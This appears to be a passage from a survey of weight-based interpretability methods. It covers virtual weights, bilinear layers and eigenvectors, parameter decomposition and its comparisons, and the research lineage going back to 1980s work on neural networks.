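When continuations of "IN" are ranked by effectiveness, "T" comes first, "E" comes second, and "utions" falls about three orders of magnitude below the best ones. Weight size is sometimes a useful guide. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text are helpful, and they point to Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights point to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those weights down the list but leaves some harmful ones near the top.

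Another feature activates at line breaks in computer code, and its weights repeat a problem from the 1980s almost exactly. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that the feature depends on position. But position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two effects nearly cancel. When Turner and colleagues plotted one effect against the other, the slope was −0.993. A reader who saw only the first set of weights would face the same problem as with the weights of 10 and −7 on two nearly identical inputs.

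Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the prediction error by only 0.01, compared with a total error of about 3.3 for the trained model. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by their size worked much worse at every level. But the 15% that remain of the 331 million virtual weights still number about 50 million, while the model itself has 2.9 million weights. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, nearly half had a positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues suspect that better scoring would not help much and that progress needs a better choice of features.

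### Layers that multiply

Another line of work changes the network so that its weights are easier to read. Gao and colleagues did this with sparse weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, did it by removing the squashing function. In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together. An output built from such units is

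output = xᵀQx

where x is the list of inputs and Q is a symmetrical table with one entry for every pair of inputs. Standard algebra then rewrites the output as

output = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

Q decomposes exactly into eigenvectors vᵢ, each a list with one number per input, and eigenvalues λᵢ, which set the size and sign of each eigenvector's effect.

In the either-or problem, for example, the inputs are two on–off values, and (x₁ − x₂)² is 1 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. Expanding the square gives a Q with 1 on the diagonal and −1 off it. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is 2, with an eigenvector proportional to (1, −1), so one picture of two cells, one positive and one negative, describes the whole solution. Because the match is squared, positive and negative matches count equally, and reversing every sign in the eigenvector changes nothing. The colour of a cell therefore still has no meaning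 by itself, but unlike in the diagram of a logistic unit, no bias or output weight has to change when the signs are reversed.

Pearce and colleagues trained such networks on handwritten digits and drew the eigenvectors as images. For each digit, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. For a 5, the two most positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top in two slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, without anyone first matching hidden units. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

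The images also showed overfitting, which Plaut and Hinton's filters could not. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors have large values at isolated pixels near the edge of the image, where digits seldom reach. Pearce and colleagues used this to design a mask, without any training or test runs, restricted to pixels that are on in less than 1% of the images. Adding the mask to an image made the network misclassify digits as the one they had chosen. A prediction made from the weights and then confirmed in the network's behaviour supports an interpretation of the weights better than a recognisable stroke in an image does.

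The method is harder to use in deeper networks because the analyst must choose which output to analyse. For a single layer, that output is the digit, but inside a language model Pearce and colleagues had to use features that another program had learned from data. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit that reverses the expected sentiment of the next word after "not", an example they acknowledge they hand-picked. Two eigenvectors gave a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to each other, but the patterns a network uses may not be.

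*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extended the approach to three layers. Its model classified photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy, and digit shapes appeared in pictures computed from the weights. Those pictures relied on the first layers being nearly linear, the same property that made expanded weights work in InceptionV1. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that the input space its models recover is stable even where the individual parts differ, as Cottrell and colleagues had conjectured about their compressor. Language models in use have gated layers with a squashing function, so, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out, anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train a model from scratch.

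### Splitting a matrix into pieces

Parameter decomposition takes an unmodified network and writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece is the outer product of two vectors, one weighting the layer's inputs and the other weighting its outputs. In a Hinton diagram of one piece, every row would be a multiple of the same row, but a diagram of the full matrix shows the sum of many pieces, so no single piece is visible.

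The sum does not determine its parts. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of

- (2, 2), (2, 2) and (1, −1), (−1, 1), or
- (2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), (1, 1).

A method therefore needs further requirements to choose between them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, require that only a few pieces matter for any one input, and that weakening or removing the others in any combination does not spoil the output. Their training includes an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination. This rules out pieces that look tidy only because the method has hidden their interactions.

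They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 pieces were in use, of which about 205, or 2%, mattered at any one position in a text. Some are easy to describe. In the second layer, one piece is active on "it", another on words that are often followed by "is", such as "there" and "it", and a third on forms of "to be". Most pieces in the attention layers are spread over several attention heads, so displaying one head at a time would have split them.

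| Version of the model | Prediction error | Share of the original training that would reach the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces scored above 0.5 for importance | 3.02 | 8% |

The difference between an error of 2.71 and one of 3.02 represents more ability than it appears to, as the last column shows. In the harder, adversarial test, the predictions differed moderately from the original model's after 20 steps of search for the worst combination, and the difference was 30 times as large after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" at that level, though they also argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. When they allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, which is good evidence that the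 method does not simply create narrower pieces whenever it has room, as the transcoders in their comparison did.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) found in *Weights Read and Write Features* that the method did not carry over well to larger models. They decomposed one matrix in each model and compared the method with their own, which ties each piece of the matrix to one feature in the model's activations. To test a piece, they gave a language model four text examples on which that piece is active and one on which another piece is active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

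| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues, with an added error signal at the matrix | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

In Cao and colleagues' experiments on Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces their method tied to a chosen feature changed that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces. With Bushnaq and colleagues' method, the ratio was 0.9, slightly worse than random. Cao and colleagues ran this competing method themselves and trained it on one matrix at a time, so a better-tuned version might do better.

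Cao and colleagues made their pieces more readable by no longer requiring them to add up to the original matrix, a requirement that had mixed or harmful effects in tests. The pieces only have to reproduce the matrix's output on the training text, with each one switched on or off by the model's activities. They describe what the matrix does on that text, as contributions did, and may be wrong for inputs unlike it. Cao and colleagues then joined the pieces into circuits by checking whether what one writes lines up with what another reads. In GPT-2 small they traced a piece for names such as NBC and Fox to another for news in general. They labelled both ends of each connection with text examples, much as Voss and colleagues labelled theirs with images.

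A more radical approach uses another network to interpret the weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes language models trained to interpret raw weights. It builds on earlier findings that statistics of the weights alone can predict how well a network performs and reveal some backdoors. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), these models reached up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases when simulating small transformers, while ordinary code handled the steps that involve no weights. This does not show that a general language model could read weights without such training.

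### Descent and resemblance

Citations and shared authors connect some of this work to the 1980s, while the rest only resembles work from that decade. The link is strongest for pictures of first-layer weights, because Hinton worked on the sound and edge filters of 1987, recommended making such pictures in 2010, and co-wrote the 2012 paper that showed 96 filters.

Le Cun and colleagues' saliency has an equally clear successor. Turner and colleagues call their effectiveness score "a direct descendant" of Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. Those methods were developed for deleting weights and had never been used to draw them, but the score based on them now determines which weights a reader sees.

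*Visualizing Weights* has a much weaker connection. Its oldest reference is from 2009, and the only paper it cites with Hinton as an author is the 2012 classifier paper. Voss and colleagues mention that researchers "especially historically" reasoned by hand about the weights of toy networks, but they don't say who. They trace their own techniques to feature visualization and to earlier work on displaying activities. Although they don't cite Hinton and Sejnowski's shifter drawing, it resembles their diagrams because it put each hidden unit's output weights directly above the input weights that explained them.

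Voss and colleagues also believed nobody before them had mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. Towell and Shavlik's rule extraction is not quite a counterexample, because the hidden units in their networks had names before training. The claim may well hold for networks that start from random weights.

The later methods form a separate lineage. Chris Olah worked on both *Visualizing Weights* and the note on interference weights, and Nicholas Turner worked on both studies of interference. Lee Sharkey worked on the papers on bilinear layers and parameter decomposition, and Cao and colleagues started from the parameter decomposition work. The work on weights that Pearce and colleagues call "early" dates from 2017 to 2021.

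Colour conventions don't share a common origin either, so readers have to check each paper's caption. Wejchert and Tesauro, and later Hinton, drew positive weights in red. Pearce and colleagues use red for negative weights and blue for positive ones, as does *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*.
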